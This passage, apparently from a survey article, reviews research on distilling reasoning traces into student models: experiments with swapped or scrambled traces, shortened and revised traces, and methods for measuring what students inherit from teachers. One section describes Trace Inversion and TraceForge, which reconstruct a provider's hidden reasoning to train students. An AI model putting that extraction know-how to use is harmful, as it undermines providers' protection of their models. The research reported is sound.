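Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not make the logs valid more often. After this training, the swapped-log model reached 99.5% accuracy on Wilson mazes but produced no valid logs. The model trained on correct logs from random mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on Wilson mazes, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

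In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues repeat the experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, using logs written in English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the figures only partly support this. On depth-first mazes, the model scored 99.3% after training on correct logs, 78.2% after training on paths alone and 76.6% after training on swapped logs. It did worse with swapped logs than with no logs on four of the five tests. On Wilson mazes, it scored 99.7% after training on paths alone, perhaps because it had seen similar puzzles before, so logs could barely improve its score. Still, the model gained from correct logs on some of the harder tests and gained almost nothing from irrelevant ones.

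### Wrong facts before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Their students were pretrained models with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Each training trace first named the type of question and then cited the relevant fact. For the incorrect version, the researchers inserted the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct answer.

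One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The passage lists a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. After training on incorrect traces, the smaller model cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but still gave the correct answer, the museum.

Incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. But these questions may not need much written reasoning, and a student that can find the answer directly has little need for the trace, correct or not. On the dataset with the Hasratyan question, training on answers alone raised the larger model's accuracy from 6.4% to 60.3%.

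### Problems that need a longer chain of steps

Students trained on irrelevant reasoning did much worse in arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems. Each sentence of a trace defines one quantity, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh, and calculates it from earlier ones. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. The program also records which quantities each step should use, so every step can be checked.

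The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides swapping traces between problems, they tried shuffling the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
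| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the swapped-trace model had almost no ability left on the longer problems. It also did worse than the model trained with no traces. The average of 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. The swapped-trace model solved every problem with four operations but only 37% of those with ten, compared with 58% for the model trained with no traces and 100% for the one trained with correct traces.

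Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes might be different because the unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid that stays the same size, whereas a longer word problem requires more steps in sequence. A language model runs a fixed number of layers for each token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, and text from another problem doesn't contain those results. This fits METR's finding that models show their steps when they can't solve a problem without writing them down.

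The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being a valid derivation. After training with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model with no traces, even though none of its traces passed the checks. However, the checks apply to the whole trace, so a trace can fail even if most of it is orderly. In the 10% condition, about a fifth of the tokens were gibberish, and the rest was an orderly calculation that the model could still use.

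Even the model trained only on correct traces didn't always write valid ones. Among its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on problems with 20 and 31.6% on problems with 23. If a developer used this model as a teacher on the hardest problems, a filter that checked only the final answer would keep all of these invalid traces. About half of them contained no grammatical or arithmetic error and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantity. The answer was usually still correct because the wrong quantity happened to have the right value, or because the calculation later multiplied it by zero. Such coincidences are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values, so the 31.6% probably overstates how often this would happen elsewhere.

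A trace can also make a model look better at planning than it is. An earlier study took the short solutions of iGSM models as evidence that they work out which quantities a question needs. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. Only 40% of this model's traces for 15-operation problems left out all the unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on short traces.

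### Whether such text deserves to be called reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate tokens" rather than "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, but object when people treat a resemblance to human working as evidence of how the model reached its answer. For example, they see no grounds for inferring a sudden insight when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha".

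They suggest thinking of the tokens as additions to the prompt that make a correct answer more likely, whether or not they mean anything to a reader. They also cite a distillation study in which a student improved substantially after training on maths traces full of incorrect calculations.

Their concern is partly practical, because in one of their studies, people who saw a model's reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. They would rather users or separate programs verified the answer. They also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. When they gave a maze model 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal, it solved only five and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

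The usual reply is that small models trained on formal puzzles may not represent large pretrained ones. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results don't justify direct conclusions about frontier systems. A model trained only on swapped logs gets no examples of a log that matches its maze, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text in which the argument is relevant to the conclusion. The Qwen3-8B results are some evidence that this difference matters. Kambhampati co-authored all three sets of experiments described so far in this section, so evidence from other researchers would also be useful.

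The standard for validity is also strict. One mistake makes an entire trace invalid, although people often reach sound conclusions through reasoning that contains a mistake. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that users can't rely on intermediate tokens to be meaningful, not that they never are. That claim holds up well, because a correct answer is weak evidence that the trace before it is valid. The experiments don't support the stronger view that the content of traces makes no difference to students, since it made a very large difference on arithmetic with more than a few steps.

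### Shorter versions of the teacher's traces

Developers often rewrite reasoning traces to make them shorter or easier to read. Bhambri and colleagues trained students of about 8 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's original traces and on summaries and explanations of them by GPT-4o-mini. The original traces gave the best accuracy. But in a separate study with 100 people, the same traces received the worst ratings for interpretability, averaging 3.39 out of 5, and scored 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort.

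*Compress-Distill* tested shortening on a larger scale. Each of its two teachers supplied about 280,000 traces with correct answers, mostly to medical and maths questions. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then shortened the traces to an average of 9% to 21% of their original length. Students trained on the short traces wrote reasoning that was typically 3 to 19 times shorter.

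The students trained on the full traces were more accurate in all 14 comparisons. These are the overall percentage scores for students that learned from the Qwen teacher with all their weights updated.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Llama 8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen 9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 55.0 |
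| gpt-oss 20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | not tested |

The last column overstates the value of reasoning because most of those students had more basic failures than a lack of reasoning. The two Qwen students kept writing until they hit the token limit on almost every question. When fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 78.1% after training on answers alone and 86.2% after training on full traces. This 8-point difference is a better estimate of what the traces contributed.

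Shortening might help only because it gives the student fewer tokens to learn. To test this, the researchers cut the full traces to the length of Ministral's versions without rewriting them. Students trained on the cut traces tended to write longer answers and usually did worse than those trained on rewritten traces, although the larger students sometimes did slightly better with the cut traces than with Ministral's. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss from a similar cut in its matched experiment, but that student could already reason well before training, and the cut was much less severe.

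Shortening the traces lowered scores most in medicine, by 4.7 to 8.5 points for the three larger students, perhaps because medical traces contain many specific facts. In maths, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored up to 12 points higher when trained on shortened traces. After training on full traces, it often reached the token limit before answering, which probably explains much of the difference.

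### Revising the student's own drafts

A rewriter can also start from the student's work. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces REDIST, a method for questions that require combining facts from several documents. The student makes four attempts at each question, and the method selects one as a draft. If the draft has the right answer, a teacher corrects and clarifies its reasoning using the documents. If the answer is wrong, the teacher also receives the correct answer and repairs the draft. REDIST then keeps the candidate trace that leads a frozen copy of the student to assign the highest probability to the correct answer.

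That selection step could favour a trace that just states the answer, the fault that caused most of the harm in Lee's experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that passing selection doesn't show that each reasoning step in a trace is correct. The students still improved. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen3-8B after training on MuSiQue questions. Two other question sets test whether the gains carried over.

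| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Best drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| New traces, written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Revised drafts, failed ones not repaired | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

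Training on answers alone accounted for most of the gain on MuSiQue but lowered accuracy on the other two sets, where the edited traces made a much larger difference. Testing the students only on MuSiQue would have suggested that the reasoning contributed about 2 points.

Students trained on new traces written without the draft scored 20 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than students trained with the full method, although both methods used the same documents and the same access to answers. This suggests that a trace is easier to learn from when it keeps part of the student's own reasoning. Repairing failed drafts added another 6 points on that test, even though the teacher saw the answer.

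Li and colleagues also adjusted the loss, because a short answer has little influence next to a long trace. They combined the average loss over all tokens with the average loss over the answer's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$$

With a 500-token trace and a 5-token answer, the answer has about 1% of the weight in ordinary fine-tuning. They set $\alpha$ to 0.15, which raises this to about 16%. When they removed the loss on the trace but left its text in the training examples, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 41.7%. Removing the loss on the answer instead lowered it to 47.8%.

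The full method also outperformed training on answers alone with three other students, but these comparisons change several things at once, including the extra weight the full method gives repaired examples. Li and colleagues define the value of a set of traces as the student's score minus that of a student trained identically but without the traces, but their headline results don't isolate this difference.

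### Reconstructing reasoning that the teacher never showed

Rewriting a trace requires the original, which many providers don't release. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) introduced Trace Inversion, which reconstructs traces from what the teacher does show. To check how closely its reconstructions matched real traces, they used it on DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public. The reconstructions were 81% as long as the originals and scored about 53 out of 100 for overlap in wording. Students trained on reconstructed traces improved substantially at reasoning.

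Two solutions to the same problem share much of their vocabulary, so overlap in wording doesn't show that a reconstruction follows the original argument. Overlap also matters less for training than whether a student learns anything from the text. *TraceForge* compares original and reconstructed reasoning more directly by training a student on each. It uses 5,000 examples from recorded sessions in which Anthropic's Fable 5 worked as a coding agent. One student trained on the recorded reasoning and answers. The other trained on the same questions and answers, but a separate model replaced the reasoning with its own version, written in the style of the student's model family.

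Both students started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model that had not been further trained to follow instructions or reason. On HumanEval+, the student trained on the recorded reasoning had a final score of 64.6%, and the student trained on the reconstructed reasoning had 68.3%. On MBPP+, their final scores were 52.4% and 59.5%. Scores varied during training.

| Training step | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,600 (final) |
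|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, recorded reasoning | 52.4 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 33.5 | 64.6 |
| HumanEval+, reconstructed | 58.5 | 56.1 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| MBPP+, recorded reasoning | 42.9 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 52.4 |
| MBPP+, reconstructed | 53.4 | 56.3 | 59.5 | 58.2 | 59.5 |

The final gap on HumanEval+ is 3.7 points, or six of the test's 164 problems. The student trained on the recorded reasoning was ahead by 10 points at step 600 and behind by 34 at step 1,200. Each student was trained only once, so the final gap could easily be chance. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the student trained on reconstructed traces scored higher at every checkpoint, though checkpoints from one run are not independent experiments.

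It is also unclear what the recorded reasoning was. *TraceForge* describes it as Fable 5's real reasoning, but also says that no provider releases the real traces. If the recordings contain summaries, the experiment compared summaries with longer reconstructions, and better results from the longer text would be less surprising. The experiment did not include a student trained on the answers alone, so it can't show how much either kind of reasoning helped.

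The paper's only author, Yan Wang, is an independent researcher who has an interest in the result because he offers access to reconstructed traces through a data service. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Wang acknowledges that it doesn't separate the effect of a familiar style from the effects of other differences between the two sets of traces.

Wang also had GPT-6.1 Sol estimate how likely each trace was to be a genuine one from the Qwen family. Genuine traces averaged 0.66 and reconstructed ones 0.68. Picking the most convincing of four reconstructions raised the average to 0.82, well above that of genuine traces, which suggests that the scores depended on how typical the text looked. The score measures plausibility, so a trace could score highly even if its argument was invalid or unrelated to how Fable 5 reached its answer.

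Trace Inversion produced the traces for the weaker of the two GPT-6.1 Sol students mentioned earlier. That student finished at 3.7% on HumanEval+ and 6.6% on MBPP+, after reaching 22.0% and 42.6% at step 900 and then beginning to repeat itself in long loops. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the student's training answers did not come from Fable 5. According to Wang, its training traces often restated the answer without deriving it. Zhang and colleagues report much better results in their own experiments, and Wang notes that they had already found their method weaker on code. The low final scores may therefore reflect a poor match between the method and long coding sessions, or an unstable training run.

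### Why seeing the answer may do less harm in some cases

The model that wrote the reconstructed traces had access to the answer, as did the teacher whose traces lowered the score of Lee and colleagues' student by 16 points. Yet training on the reconstructed traces worked at least as well as training on the recorded reasoning. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast.

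The first difference is that Lee's teacher was prompted for reasoning that reaches the answer, whereas Wang trained a model on genuine traces. If the model that wrote those traces had not seen the answers, this training pushes the generator towards $P(z \mid x, y)$, the distribution of traces that a model would write without the answer and that happen to reach it. Prompting does not train the teacher towards this distribution. The prompt clearly matters, since two neutral prompts that showed the answer without asking the teacher to justify it lowered the score of Lee's student by only 0.7 and 1.3 points. But training on genuine traces can't be enough to prevent harm, because Trace Inversion also trains its generator and still produced the worst student in Wang's comparison. Wang's generator also learned from Qwen's answers and then had to explain other models' answers, for which it had seen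 no genuine traces.

The students also differed. Lee's main student was already strong and could lose good habits, while Wang's base model had few to lose. This could explain why a base student improves overall, but not why reconstructed reasoning would beat recorded reasoning, since both of Wang's students started from the same base model. When Lee and colleagues trained a student with apparent room to improve, answer-conditioned traces raised its score, but answer-blind traces raised it much more.

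Another possible explanation is the length of the answer. A trace can give away a number in its first line and teach the student to guess, but it can't give away a long program so easily. Lee's programming results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because answer-conditioned traces lowered the student's score by about 9 points even though few of them gave away code early.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Lee's answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces came from the same model, so they differed little in general style. Wang compared an outside teacher's reasoning, possibly summarised, with text in the style of the student's own family. Reconstructed traces might therefore have some of the defects Lee found and still outperform the teacher's reasoning because they are fuller or easier for the student to learn. A familiar style can't fully explain the result, though,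 because a student trained on the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model from its own family, scored only 47.0% and 24.6%.

Researchers could separate these explanations by using an open teacher with public raw traces. They could train copies of one base model on the raw traces, on reconstructions from a trained generator, on traces from a model prompted to justify the answer, and on the answers alone. None of these papers reports that full comparison.

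## Measurements of what a student's reasoning takes from its teacher

Comparing the test scores of students trained on different traces shows which traces help, but not what the students took from them. A student that scores higher after training on R1's traces may now reason the way R1 does, or it may have learned to write at greater length and make better use of methods it already had.

Inheriting a teacher's reasoning can mean at least four things. Suppose a teacher has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, writes "Wait, I've counted the multiples of 15 twice", subtracts 6 and answers 47.

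| What a student could inherit | In the example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The student also says 47 | Final answers and test scores |
| Style | It writes "Wait" and corrects itself in the same tone | Wording and sentence structure |
| Strategy | It adds two counts and removes the overlap instead of checking all 100 numbers | The steps it takes, or how much work it gives each problem |
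| Internal computation | Its network arrives at 33 in the same way | Attention, activations and weights |

A student can inherit one aspect of its teacher's reasoning without the others. It might write "Wait" as its teacher does without catching any mistakes, or it might use its teacher's method, such as subtracting an overlap to avoid double counting, but describe it in words the teacher would never use.

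### Tracing each sentence to a source

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests what a student's reasoning takes from its teacher by generating text only from the student. This avoids two problems with the obvious test, which is to stop the student after every sentence, let the teacher continue from the same point, and compare the two continuations. A long trace has hundreds of sentences, so that test would take a lot of compute, and it is hard to judge whether two continuations take the same reasoning step.

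1. The distilled student answers problems that were not in its training data.
2. A program splits each response into sentences.
3. The teacher, the original student and the distilled student each process the whole response, which yields three probabilities for every sentence, given the question and the preceding text.
4. A fixed rule compares the three probabilities and assigns the sentence to a type.

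The probability of a sentence with $n$ tokens is the geometric mean of its token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right) = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.05 and the geometric mean is about 0.47. The plain product would make every long sentence look improbable. Scoring whole sentences also allows a rough comparison between models that tokenize text differently. The measure is related to the fine-tuning loss by $p = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the sentence.

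Call the three probabilities $p_T$ for the teacher, $p_S$ for the original student and $p_D$ for the distilled student. The rule has two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and applies these tests in order:

- A sentence is shared if all three probabilities lie within $\alpha$ of one another.
- It is a teacher sentence if $p_T$ exceeds $p_S$ by more than $\beta$.
- It is a student sentence if $p_S$ exceeds $p_T$ by more than $\beta$.
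- Anything left is boosted. Usually $p_T$ and $p_S$ are close and $p_D$ is higher than both.

Here are three invented sentences, with both thresholds set to 0.1.

| Sentence | $p_T$ | $p_S$ | $p_D$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, the multiples of 15 are in both lists." | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Teacher |
| "Let me check this on a smaller range." | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | Boosted |
| "33 + 20 = 53." | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | Shared |

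The teacher assigns the first sentence a probability 0.42 higher than the original student does. The second sentence was about equally probable under both, and training raised the student's probability to 0.75. For the third, no two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.04. The first sentence would be a student sentence if the teacher's and original student's probabilities were swapped.

Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 after ten annotators marked which differences looked negligible on charts. They chose $\beta$ separately for each model and test, between 0.05 and 0.2, to minimize overlap between the types. The exact share of each type is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but correct and incorrect responses differed in the same direction at the other values they tried.

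### What the sentences came from

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three released models. Two are DeepSeek's own students, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a later 8-billion-parameter model. The third, LIMO-v2, has 32 billion parameters but learned from only 800 examples, written by several teachers. Each model answered every AIME 2024 problem 16 times and every GPQA-Diamond question 8 times.

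Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences clustered near the beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original students could not properly produce the marker that opens a reasoning trace, and that the teachers tend to analyse the question and plan before they calculate.

In both of DeepSeek's students, correct responses contained a larger share of teacher sentences than incorrect ones on both tests. In LIMO-v2, this held only for the early part of the response. Boosted sentences were more common in the incorrect responses of the two smaller models, but in the later stages of LIMO-v2's responses, they were more common in correct ones. Distillation seems to strengthen the student's existing habits, including some bad ones in a small model, as well as add the teacher's.

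Shared sentences almost all carry out a step, such as a calculation, while boosted sentences more often check earlier work or change direction. The original students' own sentences already included some checking, so part of what looks like newly learned reflection is an old behaviour that has become more frequent.

All of this evidence is about likelihood, so it doesn't establish cause. A teacher sentence is one that the teacher was more likely to write than the original student, but the trained student could have come to write it some other way. Reinforcement learning without a teacher can also increase planning and checking, and a strong reasoning model might well give high probability to the resulting sentences.

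Liu and colleagues' best answer to this is a test in which they analyzed a student of R1 as though gpt-oss-120B had taught it. The share of teacher sentences was lower than with R1, and the share of student sentences was relatively high. So the labels pick up something specific to the real teacher, but that could be R1's phrasing as easily as its way of solving problems. The method can't separate the two, because the probability of a sentence depends on both. It also doesn't measure internal computation, since two networks can compute the same probability for a sentence in different ways.

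The link with correct answers is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison pools responses to different problems. An easy problem might lead both to a correct answer and to text that the teacher predicts well.

One result looks like an artefact of the original model's context limit. In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, nearly every sentence after about 4,000 tokens counts as a teacher sentence. The student's original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Past that point it probably gives low probability to almost any sensible text, so under the rule those sentences count as the teacher's. The other two models started from originals with longer limits and don't show the effect.

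Averaging over a sentence can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the teacher and the original student both give each token in a 30-token sentence a probability of 0.9, except for one decisive word to which the student gives 0.05. The sentence probabilities are then 0.90 for the teacher and 0.82 for the student. The difference is below 0.1, so the rule would not label it a teacher sentence, even though the decisive word came from the teacher.

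It is not yet known how far the findings extend to larger students. The two models with a clear link between teacher sentences and correct answers have at most 8 billion parameters. LIMO-v2 is larger, but its 800 training examples may have been too few for it to learn much that was new.

### Choosing training data by its teacher sentences

A better test of whether teacher sentences help is to train on more of them. Comparing $p_T$ with $p_S$ requires only the teacher and the original student, so it can be done before the distilled student is trained. Liu and colleagues took questions for which one teacher had written several responses, and kept the response with the most teacher sentences.

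They compared this with a random choice and with GRAPE, an earlier method that does nearly the reverse by keeping the response to which the student already gives the highest probability. All three training sets were the same size. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

| Teacher | Student | Random | GRAPE | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
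| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

The gain over random choice is 1.7 to 2.5 points, and its appearance in all four settings matters more than its size. In the first setting, the gain came mostly from the two AIME exams, and the MATH-500 score fell slightly. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.15 in that setting reduced the gain by 1.1 points, or nearly half. Counting teacher sentences also favours long responses. Selecting by this count did better than choosing the longest response, though at least one of the alternative rules came within a point of it.

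Students trained on the selected data wrote more teacher sentences on new problems. This is closer to causal evidence than the comparison of correct and incorrect responses, because the researchers changed the data and the scores changed with it. But selecting the data this way may have changed other things too, since a response with many teacher sentences may also contain more checking or a more thorough argument.

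The result seems to conflict with REDIST, where students learned best from edited versions of their own drafts, and with the idea that text in a familiar style is easier to learn. The candidate responses differed much less here, though, because every response to a question came from the same teacher. The choice was between more and less distinctive examples of one model's writing. A student might benefit from unfamiliar steps and still struggle with unfamiliar prose, but none of these experiments varied the two separately.

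### Gaining accuracy without agreement

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared students with their teachers more directly. They trained Qwen and Llama students with up to 7 billion parameters on short maths problems and commonsense questions, using larger models from the same families as teachers. They used hard distillation and two methods that train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The smallest Qwen student gained 10.4% in maths over ordinary fine-tuning, and the largest gained 0.2%.

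They measured agreement by counting how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, then checked whether the students that gained more also agreed more with the teacher. The rank correlation was negative on all six maths tests, from −0.09 to −0.63, though on most of them it was too weak to be reliable. They measured similarity of reasoning with BLEU, a score from machine translation for overlapping words and phrases. Its correlation with the students' performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none of the values was statistically significant.

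A student can evidently improve without becoming a close copy of its teacher. But the correlations don't show that teachers have no influence, because they compare students of different sizes, and size strongly affected how much a student gained. Distillation also brought the students' wording closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did. The teacher's scores clearly mattered too, since one student's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 5.9% when Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to them before training.

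BLEU is a poor measure of reasoning because it measures style. A student that removes the overlap between two lists but explains the step in its own words gets a low score, while one that reuses the teacher's phrases in a muddled argument can get a high one. Counting matching answers measures only whether the student and teacher reach the same answer.

Style seems to pass from teacher to student quite reliably. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tracked recurring syntactic patterns through training. The student picked up the teacher's patterns during distillation and kept them through later preference training and reinforcement learning. This makes style useful for identifying a teacher. Using a different method, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also identified R1, from ten candidates, as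 the teacher of seven of its students, as long as R1's traces were available for comparison. But the presence of a teacher's sentence patterns doesn't show how the student uses them.

### How much work each problem gets

A good reasoner spends more effort on harder problems, and researchers can measure this part of its strategy without interpreting the text it writes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces predicts how long people spend on the same problems, with an average correlation of 0.57 within a task.

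In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether R1's students keep this property. The title's first phrase is a Chinese idiom about someone who tries to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgets how to walk. The researchers tested 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six students from DeepSeek's original release, and an instruction-tuned counterpart of each student. The problems ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to everyday judgments about causes, and all had recorded human response times.

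For each model, they correlated the log of the number of tokens it wrote with the log of the human response time. They also compared each model's output lengths with R1's, standardising them within each task so that only the relative difficulty of the problems counted.

| Models | Correlation with human times | Similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | |
| Instruction-tuned counterparts (average of six) | 0.53 | 0.39 |
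| R1's students (average of six) | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The students were more accurate than their counterparts (90.0% compared with 85.7%), but the length of their reasoning tracked human difficulty less closely. They also resembled R1 slightly less than models that had never trained on its traces. This difference could be chance ($p = 0.09$), but there is no sign of the increase expected if students had learned where R1 uses more reasoning.

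Hu and colleagues explain this by a "Linear Inflation Law", under which a student multiplies its usual length by about 2.44 whatever the problem. This can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged:

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log C + \log 2.44$$

The correlation can fall from 0.53 to 0.34 only if the multiplier varies from problem to problem in a way that human difficulty doesn't predict. Hu and colleagues fitted the figure of 2.44 to each model's average length divided by its accuracy, so it describes whole models rather than single problems.

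The comparison also isn't a strict before and after, because Hu and colleagues used instruction-tuned models as the baseline, whereas DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, for example, started from the plain Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hu and colleagues attribute R1's higher correlation to reinforcement learning, but R1 is far larger than its students, and the 14 models include no small reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

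Human response time is a debatable standard of comparison. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations with human times of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models on abstract grid puzzles, so a value of 0.34 is not in itself a sign of distillation. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* found that changing a model's reasoning effort had no systematic effect on its match with human times, which suggests that the correlation depends on the relative lengths of traces, not their overall length. Similarity to R1 is more relevant to whether students inherit the teacher's reasoning, and it doesn't depend on human times.

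Effort is only one part of strategy. A student could use R1's method on every problem and still ramble on the easy ones.

### Actions and strengths

Coding agents leave a better record of their strategy because they act as well as write. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten agents fixing software bugs by their sequences of actions, such as searching a project, reading a file, editing it and running a test. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model trained on recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

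The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of two agents' pooled actions minus the average of their separate entropies. If $p$ and $q$ are the agents' distributions of actions and $m$ is the average of the two, then

$$D(p, q) = H(m) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

with the entropy $H$ in bits. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If one agent divides its actions equally between reading and testing and another only reads, the divergence is 0.81 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.31.

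The divergence between the student and its teacher was 0.25, about half that between other pairs. Their most distinctive behavior was also the same: running a test immediately after creating a file. The teacher did this at 9.7 times the baseline rate, and the student at 6.0 times.

This is the most direct evidence that a student can take over part of a strategy, because it concerns what the agent did, not how it described its work. But it comes from only one student, and the ten agents didn't include the Qwen model that student started from, so it is unknown how much closer training brought the student to Claude. Oderinwale also found that models released around the same time behave alike, and that the software that runs an agent affects the agent's habits. Student and teacher here used the same software.

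In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied inheritance on a larger scale, but only through test scores. They made specialist teachers by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on questions and answers in chemistry, physics or translation, with no reasoning in the data. Each field had three specialists, which differed in how many of the model's weights the training could change. Each specialist then wrote traces, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on those that passed a quality check. All the students had the same settings and, within a comparison, the same amount of data.

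The researchers scored every specialist and student on its training task, on other tasks in the same field, and on unrelated reasoning, maths and coding. The chemistry results show the pattern.

| How the specialist learned | Model | Trained task | Rest of the field | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| All weights | Specialist | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
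| | Student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Selected layers | Specialist | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| | Student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

The specialist trained by updating all its weights became much better at its task and worse at everything else, and so did its student, which received only text from the specialist.

Across nine pairs and three kinds of test, the rank correlation between the specialists' and students' scores was 0.957. This overstates the link, because some tests are easier than others for every model. Scores near 90 in physics and near 30 in chemistry would line up whatever the students had learned. A stricter test by Tu and colleagues, which shuffled the pairings only within each field, still gave a $p$-value of 0.009. The scores themselves are also fairly convincing. In five of the nine groups of three, the students ranked in the same order as their teachers, and in each of the other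 four only one adjacent pair was swapped.

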